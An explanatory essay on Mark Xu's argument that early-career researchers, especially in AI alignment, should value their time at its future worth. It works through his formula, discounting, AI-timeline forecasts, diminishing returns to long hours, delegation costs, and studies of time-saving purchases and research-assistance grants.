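# Mark Xu's "Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think" and the case for buying research time

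## What the post claims and where the idea came from

*Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think* is a short essay about how much people early in their careers should pay to save time. Its author, Mark Xu, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Xu argues that people who expect their work to become very valuable should already price an hour of their time at close to that future value, even while they are students or junior workers who can earn little. Xu posted the essay on his own website on October 18, 2021, with link posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given time and money, and it supplies many of the people and much of the funding in AI safety.

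In the essay, Xu counts himself among the people working on alignment. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, appeared among his posts two months after the essay.

### Putting a price on an hour

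Many people in Xu's circle "value their time" at a set dollar figure. This hourly value of time is the most a person should pay to save one hour, given what they would do with it. Someone who sets it at $50 should pay up to $50 to save an hour, and should also accept $50 for an hour of work that brings them nothing but the money. The figure lets them make small decisions without thinking each one through.

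Xu adds that someone who values their time at $50 an hour need not pay $50 to avoid an hour of assembling furniture, because they might enjoy the job or learn something from it. The $50 figure applies to an hour that has no benefit to them.

The rule was already familiar on LessWrong. In *Collating widely available time/money trades*, Ryan Carey (2012) proposed setting a single rate of $x an hour, buying free time when it costs less than that and selling it only for more. He called this "the only unexploitable way to behave". Without a single rate, a person might pay a cleaner $40 to free an hour, then in effect sell that hour for $10 by spending it hunting for a $10 discount. They would be $30 poorer with no more free time than before.

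Xu accepts the rule but disputes the number most people put into it, which is what they can earn in an hour with their present skills. Besides earning pay, a software engineer who works for an hour gets slightly better at software engineering, which raises what they will earn in every later hour. Xu thinks that early in most careers this improvement is plausibly worth more than the hour's pay, and the current wage doesn't include it.

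### An hour now becomes an hour at the end

Xu argues that the price a person should pay to save an hour now is set by the value of an hour at the end of their career (the end-of-career value). He assumes that people do each hour of work with slightly more skill than the one before. Someone who pays to save an hour this week, and works in it, therefore reaches every later level of skill sooner. If they still retire on the same day, they gain one more hour of work at the end of their career, when they are most skilled. Xu works this out in a formula and an example of a trader whose pay climbs from $100 to $1,000 an hour.

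The same reasoning makes lost time a bigger loss. If a person burns out for a year in what would have been a forty-year career, the year they lose is effectively the last one, when they would have had thirty-nine years of experience. Xu calls this a disaster and says vacations have a milder form of the same effect.

In a later comment on the EA Forum, Xu illustrated the idea by comparing ten people who each give 10% of their working time to a cause for forty years with one person who works on it full time for forty years. Both arrangements supply forty years of labour. The part-timers together supply ten years of work at each experience level from zero to three years, while the full-timer works one year at each level from zero to thirty-nine. Xu thought a year from someone with twenty years of experience could plausibly be worth ten years from people with three. He allowed for two exceptions: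 labour might be worth more now than later, and a volunteer whose day job resembles the volunteering keeps learning at work.

### What Xu recommends

Xu's general advice is to value one's time more and to "aggressively" take opportunities to save it, even when the spending seems silly given what one can produce today. His specific advice is mostly about managing a career.

Xu suggests that people with high expected earnings might take out loans to have resources while they are young. His only example of what to buy is tutoring, which he thinks is likely to be worth the interest on the loan if it helps someone graduate sooner.

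Xu's argument also makes free time more valuable. Developing a skill a year sooner raises the value of what a person produces later, so he thinks that what people do with their evenings "actually kind of matters". He applies the same reasoning to the standard advice that the young have plenty of time to explore. A promising alignment researcher who takes a year off college to travel will have a year less research experience when it counts most. Xu still thinks exploration is probably a good idea, but he objects that people weigh it against the little they would have produced that year instead of the growth they would have gained.

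The last recommendation is for people with money to give. Xu writes that finding promising young people and spending heavily to speed up their careers "probably has pretty good altruistic returns", and that the money could be given or lent. He invited readers who thought they fitted the description to email him. The advice is consistent with his comments on his earlier post *Money Can't (Easily) Buy Talent*, where he said that he did not think the large EA funders were particularly short of money, and that people who could do useful things with it were scarcer. If so, a funder may do better by speeding up a capable person it has already found than by trying to hire another. He also said that he would rather see someone become a mentor than earn money to hire one, which implies a limit on how much of this career growth a funder can pay for.

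Xu doesn't recommend hiring a cleaner, ordering takeout, or buying any other household service. The only domestic chore he mentions is the furniture, which he uses to show where the rule fails. The advice about cleaners and takeout comes from older writing about time and money.

### Bye's price list

Lynette Bye's *How Much is Your Time Worth?* (2019) is the fullest example of that strand. Bye, a productivity coach who founded EA Coaching, starts with a client who got little done during a heatwave and had not thought of buying an air conditioner.

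Bye offers several ways to estimate the value of an hour of one's time. One is to look at what an extra hour could earn, for instance by tutoring. Another is to estimate the value of what the hour produces, for which she uses a survey by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Leaders of EA organisations valued their latest junior hire, over three years, at a median of $450,000 and an average of $1,050,000, or $75 and $175 an hour at 2,000 hours a year. For senior hires, the hourly figures were $500 and $1,233. Bye suspects that these numbers are too high, but notes that even a tenth of the averages would be $17.50 an hour for a junior hire and about $120 for a senior one.

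In her own calculations, she values time at a modest $30 an hour and compares what various purchases cost for the time they save. The table converts her prices per minute into prices per hour.

| Purchase | Price of one saved hour | Worth it at $30 an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent (a bottled meal) in place of a homemade smoothie | $6 to $12 | Yes |
| Air conditioner, four weeks of extreme heat | $12 | Yes |
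| Air conditioner, two weeks of extreme heat | $21 | Yes |
| Uber shared by three people, in place of the train | $21 | Yes |
| House cleaner | $25 | Yes, narrowly |
| Takeout | $33 | Not quite |
| Laundry service | $70 | No |

Bye acknowledges that her estimates are rough. For the air conditioner figures, she assumes that a worker loses eight hours of output in a week above 35°C. For the laundry figure, she assumes half an hour saved in intervals of five or ten minutes. She also tells people with less than six months of savings to be more careful.

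Some of the spending on this list saves time, such as hiring a cleaner, and some makes the hours people already work more productive, such as buying an air conditioner. Xu's tutor is closer to the second kind, since the student still has to do the studying.

The results of Bye's method also depend heavily on the hourly value used. At $30, the cleaner and the takeout are close to break-even, while the laundry service costs more than twice what the saved time is worth. At $15, a typical student wage, a buyer would choose only the Soylent and, in a long hot summer, the air conditioner. At $100, everything on the list is cheap, including the laundry service. Bye values an hour at what it can earn or produce now, so by her method a student should buy very little.

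### Wiblin's undergraduate

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had already challenged that conclusion in a Facebook post. A commenter copied the post under *How Much is Your Time Worth?* in reply to a question about people who do not work for pay. Wiblin imagines someone who, by age 35, will do highly valuable work for fifty or sixty hours a week and earn a peak income of $100 an hour. At 19, the same person can earn only $15 an hour in hospitality, and extra study soon stops helping. So they spend a lot of time having fun, because they seem to give up nothing by doing so.

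Wiblin thinks this is an illusion. If career progress depends purely on how fast someone learns, a day of training now brings peak productivity forward by about a day. The true opportunity cost of a student's hour (the value of its best alternative use) is then close to $100.

Xu hedged this claim heavily. People become more productive partly by growing older, which studying can't speed up. Much of what helps a career comes from socialising, following random interests and looking after one's mental health, and people who skip those things often run into trouble later. Some careers, such as radiology, require fixed steps that take the same number of years whatever the student does. People also want to have fun. He therefore concluded only that the opportunity costs of talented young people are higher than they look, "maybe much higher".

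Wiblin's practical lessons are close to Xu's, though some are more about everyday living. He wanted students to have a good laptop and desk, a quick commute, a quiet room, a decent bed and help with their health, all of which well-paid forty-year-olds buy without much thought. He thought it was a waste for students to wait tables only because they had no collateral to borrow against their future income, a problem Xu's loans would solve. Wiblin was also describing his younger self. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had not valued his time much as an early undergraduate, partly because a person with little money feels obliged to waste time to save money.

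*The value of time as a student*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that some activities, such as thinking or reading, are worth about as much whenever one does them, while paid work is worth far more after graduation. Students should therefore think now and earn later. Yet they take dull jobs at low wages, and three of them will spend an hour fetching discarded furniture that they would not pay a hundred dollars for. A revised version, *Using time effectively as a student*, concludes that students should value their time about as highly before graduating as after, unless they urgently need money and cannot borrow. This argument assumes less than Wiblin's, since it holds even for someone whose skills never improve, provided they have something worth doing early.

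### What Xu adds

The central idea predates Xu's post, which cites neither Bye nor Wiblin. Xu's formula lets readers check the idea, but it also changes the claim slightly. Wiblin's student gains an extra hour at the peak of a career, before productivity declines with age, while Xu's gains it at the very end. The two are the same only for someone who retires at their most productive, and Xu concedes that he has left out the effects of ageing.

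He also applies discounting, which values a later gain less than the same gain now because money can earn a return in the meantime. At 7% a year, an hour that will be worth $1,000 in ten years is worth about $500 today.

The application to alignment is also Xu's own. He supposes that the most valuable alignment work will happen in the ten years or so before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He uses 2055 as the date, from Holden Karnofsky's summary of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. On these assumptions, a researcher should aim to be as good as possible between 2045 and 2055. Saving time early then has a different benefit than in the general argument. A year saved in 2021 gives Xu one more year of experience before that decade, which makes him slightly more skilled throughout it but adds no hours of work at peak skill. Xu notes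 that time saved during the decade would be very valuable. He also says that he has not modelled how present research helps build the field, and that this may matter more than anything else about his current work.

Xu's essay received a modest response. On LessWrong's *Time (value of)* page, it has 58 points and 10 comments, compared with 79 points and 22 comments for Bye's post. One EA Forum reader commented, labelling the remark as sarcasm, "A suspicious conclusion coming from a young altruist!" The EA Forum's topic page on trading money for time, *Resource tradeoffs*, recommends two works as further reading: Bye's post and a 2015 piece by Owen Cotton-Barratt on how to value time and energy.

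## Why an hour saved now might be worth an end-of-career hour

In *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think*, Xu starts from an experience curve, W(t), the value a person produces per hour once they have t hours of experience. That value can be a wage or, for altruists, impact. Take someone who has n hours of experience today and will have m hours when they stop working. Their future earnings are the area under the curve between those points:

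∫ₙᵐ W(t) dt

People who price an hour at their current wage assume that saving one adds W(n) to this total. In Xu's argument the extra hour comes at the end of the career instead, so the total becomes

∫ₙᵐ⁺¹ W(t) dt

and the gain is the thin slice between m and m + 1, which is almost exactly W(m). Pricing an hour at the current wage is therefore too low by W(m) − W(n).

Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour now and expects to earn $1,000 an hour after 20,000 more hours of work, or ten years at 2,000 hours a year. If future earnings aren't discounted, the trader should pay up to $1,000 to free an hour for work, even though that hour brings in only $100 now.

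### Where the other $900 comes from

If the trader's wage rises evenly, each hour of experience adds 4.5 cents to the hourly rate. An extra hour today earns $100. It also puts the trader one hour further along the curve in each of the 20,000 hours that follow, so each of those hours pays 4.5 cents more. Those small raises add up to $900. In general,

W(m) = W(n) + ∫ₙᵐ W′(t) dt

where W′(t) is the raise that one more hour of experience brings at that point on the curve. The value of an hour is today's wage plus all the later raises it causes.

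Labour economists calculate the value of time the same way. Heckman's (2023) lecture notes define the opportunity cost of a worker's time as the after-tax wage plus the effect of an extra hour on the present value of all later after-tax earnings. The tax matters to the trader, who would buy time with taxed income.

The curve also makes long careers disproportionately valuable. Xu compares one career of 160,000 hours with two of 80,000 and notes that the second half of the long career begins with 80,000 hours of experience. The trader earns $11 million in 20,000 hours. If the wage kept climbing at the same pace, the trader would earn $40 million in 40,000 hours, nearly four times as much. If the wage stopped rising at $1,000 an hour, the total would be $31 million.

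### Discounting

Xu then discounts the trader's $1,000 over ten years at 7% a year and gets about $500. He skips the general equation because he doubts it would add much clarity, but writing it out changes the answer. The trader earns the first $100 of the $1,000 today and the rest through raises of $90 a year over the ten years. Discounting each raise from the date it arrives gives a total of about $750.

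The difference is much larger in a long career. Suppose the trader reaches $1,000 an hour after ten years and stays there for another thirty. Adding an hour at the end of the career gives the right undiscounted total, but discounting that hour over forty years leaves only $67. The extra hour is still worth about $750, because all the raises it produces come within the first ten years.

The table extends the calculation to other paths from $100 to $1,000. None of its figures are Xu's. It includes a 20% column because Xu thinks altruists may need a much higher discount rate than investors, since some opportunities to do good will not be available later.

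| How the wage rises from $100 to $1,000 | No discounting | 7% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each year for ten years | $1,000 | $750 | $510 |
| By the same percentage each year for ten years | $1,000 | $680 | $400 |
| By the same amount each year for forty years | $1,000 | $410 | $220 |

One LessWrong commenter objected that over several decades, discounting and investment outweigh most other considerations. The commenter included time invested in a family and the risks that build up over the years, as well as interest rates. The objection is strong for someone whose skills grow slowly over a whole career, as in the last row, but weaker for someone who learns most of what they will ever know in the first ten years. Even at a 20% discount rate, the fast learner's hour is worth about five times the current wage.

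### Hours or years

All these figures assume that the wage rises because the trader works. Some of the rise may come with age, credentials or the passing of time, and saving an hour does not speed those up. If half of the rise comes from these other causes, an extra hour brings $450 of later raises instead of $900. The hour's value then falls from $1,000 to $550 undiscounted, or to about $430 discounted at 7%. If experience contributes nothing, the hour is worth only the current wage of $100, and the people Xu set out to correct would be right to value it that way.

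Several LessWrong commenters doubted that career progress depends mainly on the number of hours worked. One noted that employers can see little of a worker's experience and usually count it in years. Another compared research with athletics, where four hours of deliberate practice a day may teach as much as eight. A third, then an undergraduate, expected the same hours to count for more after college, in a better position at a better-known organisation. That student would have traded two hours then for one later, and thought that working sixty hours a week for one year could advance a career less than working thirty hours a week for two.

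The student's objection challenges the formula's assumption that every hour moves a person the same distance along one curve. If each hour moves them further once they have a credential, an early hour of low-status work is worth its pay plus whatever small raise it causes, and the most valuable hours are those that bring the credential closer. This fits Xu's suggestion of hiring a tutor to graduate sooner better than his general advice to save time.

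Economists have tried to measure how much of wage growth comes from working. Imai and Keane (2004), in *Intertemporal Labor Supply and Human Capital Accumulation*, fitted a model in which people choose how much to work and save, knowing that work builds skill. They estimated that learning by doing played a significant role in wage growth, although the model allowed for age and chance to explain all of it. Their data covered white American men born between 1957 and 1964, observed up to age 36.

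Keane (2014), in *Effects of Permanent and Transitory Tax Changes*, reports that in the model, young workers' future return on an hour of work is roughly as large as the wage, so the hour is worth about twice what it pays. Between the ages of 20 and 36, the average wage in the data rose by 90%, while the estimated value of an hour rose by only 13%. The value of an hour is therefore nearly constant in the model, at least over those years, which is close to Xu's formula without discounting, where it would be exactly constant over a career.

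The estimates support Xu's reasoning, but the effect is smaller for ordinary workers than in his example. An ordinary young worker's time was worth about twice the wage, whereas the trader's is worth seven or ten times the wage because Xu assumed that pay would rise tenfold. In the model, some skill also fades each year, which has much the same effect as a higher discount rate. Wages flatten in a worker's forties and fall in their fifties and sixties, so an hour at the end of a career pays less than one at the peak.

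The evidence is also indirect. Young men work long hours for low pay, and the model explains this as an investment in skill. Older models, which ignored learning, explained the same pattern by assuming that people are very unwilling to shift work from one year to another. Time on the job is also only one possible source of early wage growth. *Dynamic skill accumulation, education policies, and the return to schooling* (Belzil, Hansen and Liu, 2017) considers four: hours worked, education, cognitive skill, and differences between people that the data do not record.

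### When the important work has a deadline

Xu's alignment case, in which most of the valuable work falls in the ten years or so before transformative AI (TAI), needs a different formula. Call a researcher's experience at the start of that period a, and their experience at the end b. If work outside the period has no value of its own, the researcher's contribution is

∫ₐᵇ W(t) dt

An hour saved before the period moves both limits up by one hour. The researcher gains an hour at the highest level of skill and loses one at the lowest, so the saved hour is worth W(b) − W(a). An hour saved during the period moves only the upper limit, so it is worth W(b).

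An hour saved before the decade can be worth much less than one saved during it. Suppose that a researcher's hour is worth $600 at the start of the decade and $1,000 at the end. An hour saved beforehand is worth $400, and one saved during the decade is worth $1,000. If the researcher has already learned nearly everything by the start, so that the value of an hour rises only from $950 to $1,000, the early hour is worth just $50. Xu described the difference between the two cases but put no figures on it. With TAI expected in 2055, a researcher starting out in 2021 would have 24 years to learn before the decade began. That researcher's time would be worth close to its final value under the general argument, but could be worth a small fraction of that under the version with a deadline.

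A deadline also limits how much anyone can learn. Xu imagines that this century is especially important, so that work done after it counts for much less. In that case, saving a year for someone who starts a career in 2080 adds a year of work done with about twenty years of experience, compared with about ten for someone who starts in 2090.

### Founder effects

The most damaging objection to the alignment case came from a LessWrong commenter who thought Xu's time was much more valuable in 2021 than it would be ten years later. The commenter argued that if the alignment problem can be solved at all, the people who will solve it belong to a field and a network that were taking shape then. In the commenter's view, early decisions about that field would matter more than any skill Xu might gain later.

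The commenter's example was Google co-founder Larry Page. Page now controls billions of dollars and a large workforce, but an hour of his time twenty years earlier had a decent chance of deciding whether Google succeeded. The commenter admitted that hardly anyone could have picked Page out from other founders at the time. That weakens the example, since a young researcher can't know whether they are in Page's position.

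In the formula, the value of an hour depends on the date as well as on experience, and an early date may matter more than experience. Xu's advice to put a high price on time still holds, and the case for it may even be stronger. But if founder effects dominate, as Xu conceded they might, a young researcher should spend that time building the field now instead of training for a later decade.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, had already examined which kinds of work are best done early. Direct research on a distant threat may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research is worth less than a tenth as much now as later. But work that sets a movement's direction or helps it grow could be worth ten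 times as much if done now, and an early hour spent recruiting people might yield a hundred hours of labour later.

Ord also counts education among the things to do early, because someone who trains sooner has longer to use the skills. He therefore agrees with the commenter about building the field and with Xu about training, and the choice between them depends on how quickly each produces results. He thinks some direct research is also worth doing early. It can show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to focus on, give the field academic credibility, and help with fundraising and recruiting. A long line of research may also need an early start because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord is unsure how many years ahead it should begin.

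When Ord wrote, he had in mind surveys that put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for early investments to yield results.

### Has the decade already begun?

Xu's date of about 2055 came from a forecast with a very wide range. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast, now expects much faster progress.

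The change follows a study by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but METR was free to publish its main conclusions. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which sets out those conclusions, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI itself is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

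Cotra infers that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not multiplied in the same way, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Improving them takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra settles on a speed-up of perhaps ten times today. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. She writes that simply extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

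Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a similar view. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

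If TAI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the decade before it, which Xu was preparing for, started in 2017 or 2018, and he was already well into it when he wrote the essay. Ord, who disagrees with the short forecasts, told Wiblin in July 2026, four months before METR's report, that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, that decade may not have started yet.

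An hour saved now is worth less if AI will soon replace human researchers, because the extra experience has less time to improve later work. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $100 an hour and, like the trader's, that value rises by $90 a year. If the replacement comes in one year, an hour saved today is worth $190 without discounting, which is the $100 it produces now plus $90 in later improvements. With two years left it is worth $280, and with ten it is worth $1,000. The end-of-career shortcut fails here because an hour of human research after the replacement might be worth almost nothing. Adding up the raises still works if the sum stops when the skill stops being useful.

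Until that point, AI could make human hours more valuable. If AI lets a researcher do ten times as much in an hour, wasting an hour loses ten times as much work. Experience might matter more if the scarce skill becomes choosing what the AI systems should work on and noticing when their results are wrong. Or the curve might flatten if a newcomer with a good AI system can do what once took ten years to learn. METR's findings are about research that makes AI more capable, and alignment research may not speed up by the same amount.

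Short timelines therefore give an experienced alignment researcher a strong reason to save time now, because the work is urgent and an hour of it already produces a lot. A student who can't yet contribute has much less reason to value an hour now at what it would be worth in 2045, unless Ord is right about how long is left.

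## Whether money turns into productive research hours

Xu's formula gives the monetary value of an hour of work, but someone who pays a cleaner gets an hour free from cleaning. The formula applies if they spend that hour on research. Watching television instead would give them some rest but no output or experience. The conversion rate is the share of a saved hour that becomes productive work or learning.

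Suppose a cleaning visit costs $60 and frees two hours for a researcher, and each extra hour of the researcher's work is worth $100, including the value of what they learn from it.

| Conversion rate | Extra research | Value of the research | Result after paying $60 | Extra free time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | $200 | $140 gain | None |
| 50% | 1 hour | $100 | $40 gain | 1 hour |
| 0% | None | $0 | $60 loss | 2 hours |

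At any conversion rate above 30%, the research alone is worth more than the visit costs. Free time also has value. If the researcher would pay $20 to swap an hour of cleaning for an hour off, the visit gains them $60 at a conversion rate of 50% and loses them $20 at zero. For someone who would pay $30 or more for the swap, hiring the cleaner is worthwhile however they use the time.

The smaller the share of saved time that goes to research, the more each extra research hour costs. One EA Forum user estimated that grocery delivery costs about $13 for each hour it saves, and a weekly cleaner about $60. If half of the saved time goes to research, and the value of the remaining free time is ignored, an extra research hour costs about $26 with grocery delivery and $120 with a cleaner.

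Hiring a cleaner frees up hours, while coaching, a better laptop or a quiet office raises output per hour. The conversion rate doesn't matter for this second kind of purchase as long as the person keeps working the same hours. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year, worth $100 each on average, produces $200,000 of value. A $2,000 laptop then pays for itself within a year if it makes them 1% more productive. But hardly anyone could detect a 1% change in their own research output, so it is easy to convince oneself that the laptop is worth buying. And if its owner finishes the same work sooner and stops, the laptop has freed up hours as a cleaner would, and the conversion rate matters again.

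### Who can use an extra hour

Many workers can't turn a free hour into more pay. One LessWrong commenter on Xu's post pointed out that employers usually set the schedules of hourly staff, and salaried staff gain almost nothing from an extra hour except a slightly better chance of a bonus or promotion. The self-employed have to wait for customers and suppliers.

An average hour can be worth much more than a marginal one. *The Impact you can (and can't) Make in an Hour*, a post about how effective altruists value their time, gives the example of a teacher who earns $1,000 a week for 40 weeks and could make about $400 a week in a summer job. With the summer job, the teacher would average about $860 a week over the year, but giving up a summer week would cost only about $400. For software engineers, the author guesses that a marginal hour is worth a quarter to a half of an average one.

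The post then works out what an hour of volunteering costs in lost donations when the donor earns $100 an hour on average. It assumes that a marginal hour earns half as much, that the donor gives away half of any extra pay, and that only half of the volunteering time would otherwise have gone to work. Donations then fall by $12.50. The last assumption is a 50% conversion rate from freed time to work.

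A commenter replied that marginal hours can also be worth more than average ones. A junior doctor on $25 an hour might earn one and a half times that for overtime and about three times that for covering a shift, partly because a doctor who already knows the patients is worth more than one who doesn't. The author answered that a software engineer who worked 80 hours a week instead of 40 would need to end up earning at least $300,000, rather than a typical $150,000, for the extra hours to be worthwhile, and that very few do.

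Another of Xu's readers imagined a dishwasher whose pay rises from $5 an hour to $50 over a career. By Xu's formula, two free hours at the weekend are worth $100. But the restaurant is closed, practising at home brings no raise, and after twenty years there is little left to learn, so the two hours would add nothing to the dishwasher's earnings. The commenter concluded that Xu's rule fits people who are rewarded for results but not people paid for their time.

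Most alignment researchers can gain from working extra hours. Someone on an independent grant can usually choose to work on a Saturday, and other researchers will judge the result without asking how long it took. A researcher who cares about impact also gains from a better result even if no one pays for it. This answers the objection about salaries, but it doesn't show that anyone can think well for more hours in a day.

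### How many hours are productive

Another LessWrong user argued that dividing a salary by hours worked makes little sense for research, because much of the value comes in short flashes of insight. These depend on good conversations, mentorship, experience and happiness, and a person can't get more of them by sitting at a desk for longer. The same user would also pay more to avoid a chore that takes fifteen minutes of puzzling over something complicated than one that takes fifteen minutes of waiting. A reader replied that after a day's work they had no "thinking energy" left, so they couldn't use free time in the evening for anything demanding. For that reader, buying an extra evening hour would add almost no productive research time, while avoiding an errand that interrupts a good morning might save much more time than the errand takes.

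The best numbers on long hours come from factory work. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, used records of about 210 munitions workers in a British factory during the First World War. Most were paid by the piece, so the records cover their output as well as their hours. Across 122 weekly observations, output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less. Total output peaked at about 63 hours, and workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56.

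Most of this doesn't show up in average output per hour, which was only a fifth lower in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one, even though the extra 14 hours added nothing. If research followed the same curve, the people most desperate to save time would gain the least research from saving it. The two hours freed by the cleaner would be worth $200 to someone who works 45 hours a week, less than $100 to someone who works 56, and nothing to someone who works 63.

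Turning fuze bodies is very different from research, and a wartime workforce may push through tiredness that would slow people down in peacetime. The records also leave out workers who were off sick, so they may understate the harm from long hours. For hard thinking, returns could start to fall well before 49 hours. Still, diminishing returns favour purchases that raise output per hour, such as a better laptop, over those that add hours, such as a cleaner, because the added hours come at the end of the week, when output per hour is lowest.

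Some work has the opposite pattern. One LessWrong user argued that in an early startup, two people working 60 hours each usually achieve much more than three people working 40, even though the total is the same, because every new person needs coordinating. A founder or the lead of a small research team may get more from a 50th hour than the munitions figures imply, if they can still think clearly by then.

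### Burnout and vacations

In *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think*, Xu counts both burnout and vacations as time lost from the end of a career. At 2,000 working hours a year, a year of burnout loses 2,000 hours and a two-week vacation loses 80. The vacation therefore makes up for the lost time if it lowers the chance of a year-long burnout by four percentage points, or if it makes the rest of that year's work about 4% more productive. Neither figure depends on how much an hour is worth, because lost and saved hours have the same value in the formula.

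Xu's reasoning about burnout is a good argument for taking more rest. His claim about vacations holds only if rest doesn't improve later output, and the munitions records suggest that it does. Working the same total hours without a day off cut a week's output by about 10%. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, with 22 fewer hours of work.

*Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) also examines how output relates to hours and days worked in neighbouring weeks. Pencavel hypothesises that a long week leaves too little time to recover, so work suffers afterwards. Both papers are about weekly rest, and a fortnight abroad may have different effects. But a researcher who gives up every weekend to gain experience sooner could easily end up accomplishing less.

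### The work of delegating

The price of a service leaves out the customer's own effort. Someone has to find the cleaner, explain the job, check the result and deal with any problems. If that takes half an hour, the $60 visit frees only an hour and a half. At a conversion rate of 50%, the researcher gains $75 of research and comes out $15 ahead, instead of $40. If the effort takes an hour, they lose $10. It shrinks with repetition, so hiring the same cleaner regularly is a better buy than hiring a new one each time.

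Quality is harder to price. A business designs its service for its typical customer, who may want things the researcher doesn't need, and it can do worse work where the customer won't notice. The risk grows with each extra intermediary. One LessWrong commenter described a job putting up signs at a college. A colleague asked the facilities director, who hired a contractor, who sent a crew. The crew did a bad job, but the contractor had already been paid and the director didn't want to draw attention to it.

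Another drawback of handing over research tasks is that people learn by doing them, whereas they have little left to learn from chores like laundry. A junior researcher who pays someone else to write their code saves time but may lose the practice that makes an early hour valuable in Xu's argument. A senior researcher who has written such code for years loses very little, and will also find it easier to explain the job and judge the result.

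Assistants cost little compared with the value of the time it takes to use them well. An EA Forum user said remote assistants cost $6 to $30 an hour. If a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour, twenty minutes spent explaining a job costs about $33, more than the assistant's pay for an hour. According to *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, a 2024 essay on Gwern.net, some remote-assistant companies make clients fill in forms and take a short course on using an assistant before assigning them one.

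The essay applies the same point to AI tools. It suggests that before blaming an AI model for failing to save time, users ask whether a capable person could do the task for free, with no memory of earlier jobs and only emails to work from. If explaining the task and checking the result would take longer than doing the work, a better or cheaper model won't help. The author was spending about $50 a month on AI and would have struggled to spend twice that. Feedback from several models added less than 5% to the value of a short piece about why cats bite, which took an hour or two to write and which the author valued at about $100. But the author would have paid the full $100 for a system that could turn a one-sentence idea into a finished draft in the right style and put it in the right place on the site. With about ten such ideas a month, that would justify spending $1,000 a month.

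The models have improved greatly since then, but the estimate of a twelvefold speed-up comes from staff at Anthropic, a company with strong reasons to reorganise itself around AI. A lone researcher with scattered notes and no settled way of checking a model's work could pay for the same model and save far less time.

### What happened when people got help

The best-known experiment on buying time measured happiness. Researchers had sixty adults spend $40 on a time-saving purchase one weekend and $40 on a material purchase on another. According to *New research*, a University of British Columbia (UBC) release, they were happier after the time-saving purchase than after the material one. That supports counting free time as a benefit in itself, but the experiment did not track what anyone produced. UBC also reported that almost half of 850 millionaires surveyed spent nothing on outsourcing tasks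 they disliked. They may undervalue their time, or they may have found that delegating takes more effort than it seems to.

A much larger trial found that time-saving vouchers improved happiness no more than cash did. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) studied 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for meals or laundry, expected to save three to seven hours a week. Another group received the same value in cash, and a control group received only the survey payments that everyone got. The vouchers clearly reduced the burden of housework, but well-being, stress and conflict at home improved by similar amounts in all three groups.

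Among the 30% of women in the trial who owned all or part of a business, those with vouchers earned 343 shillings (about $3) more than those with cash, and 309 more than those in the control group. This fits the idea that people turn saved time into income when they control their own hours, but it is a small piece of evidence from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had not predicted it.

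For research output, the closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2015, the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation set up a fund for early-career clinicians who also do research and whose family caregiving was cutting into their work. Jagsi, Beeland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Doris Duke Charitable Foundation Fund to Retain Clinical Scientists* that the money can pay for research coordinators, statisticians, administrative help, coaching or relief from some clinical duties, but not for childcare.

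The University of Alabama at Birmingham ran a stricter version, in which the money could buy only help with research. *Providing resource to hire "extra hands"* (Gibson, Duffort and colleagues, 2025) reports on 28 researchers who received an average of $36,000 each, about $1 million in total. Two to three years later, 26 were still in academia. They credited the funding with more than 200 manuscripts and had won 15 new federal research grants. Their scores for caregiving burden fell from 37 to 30 on a scale from 10 to 50.

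These are good results, but the evaluation had no control group. Only four applicants did not get an award, and the university chose not to survey them. The awards began during the pandemic, so caring for a family probably became easier for everyone over the same period. Retention is also less striking than it sounds, because Gibson and colleagues note that over 40% of physicians leave academic medicine within ten years. If they left at a steady rate, three or four out of 28 would leave in under three years, compared with the two who did. The researchers wrote about seven manuscripts each, which is more impressive, but nobody knows how many they would have written anyway.

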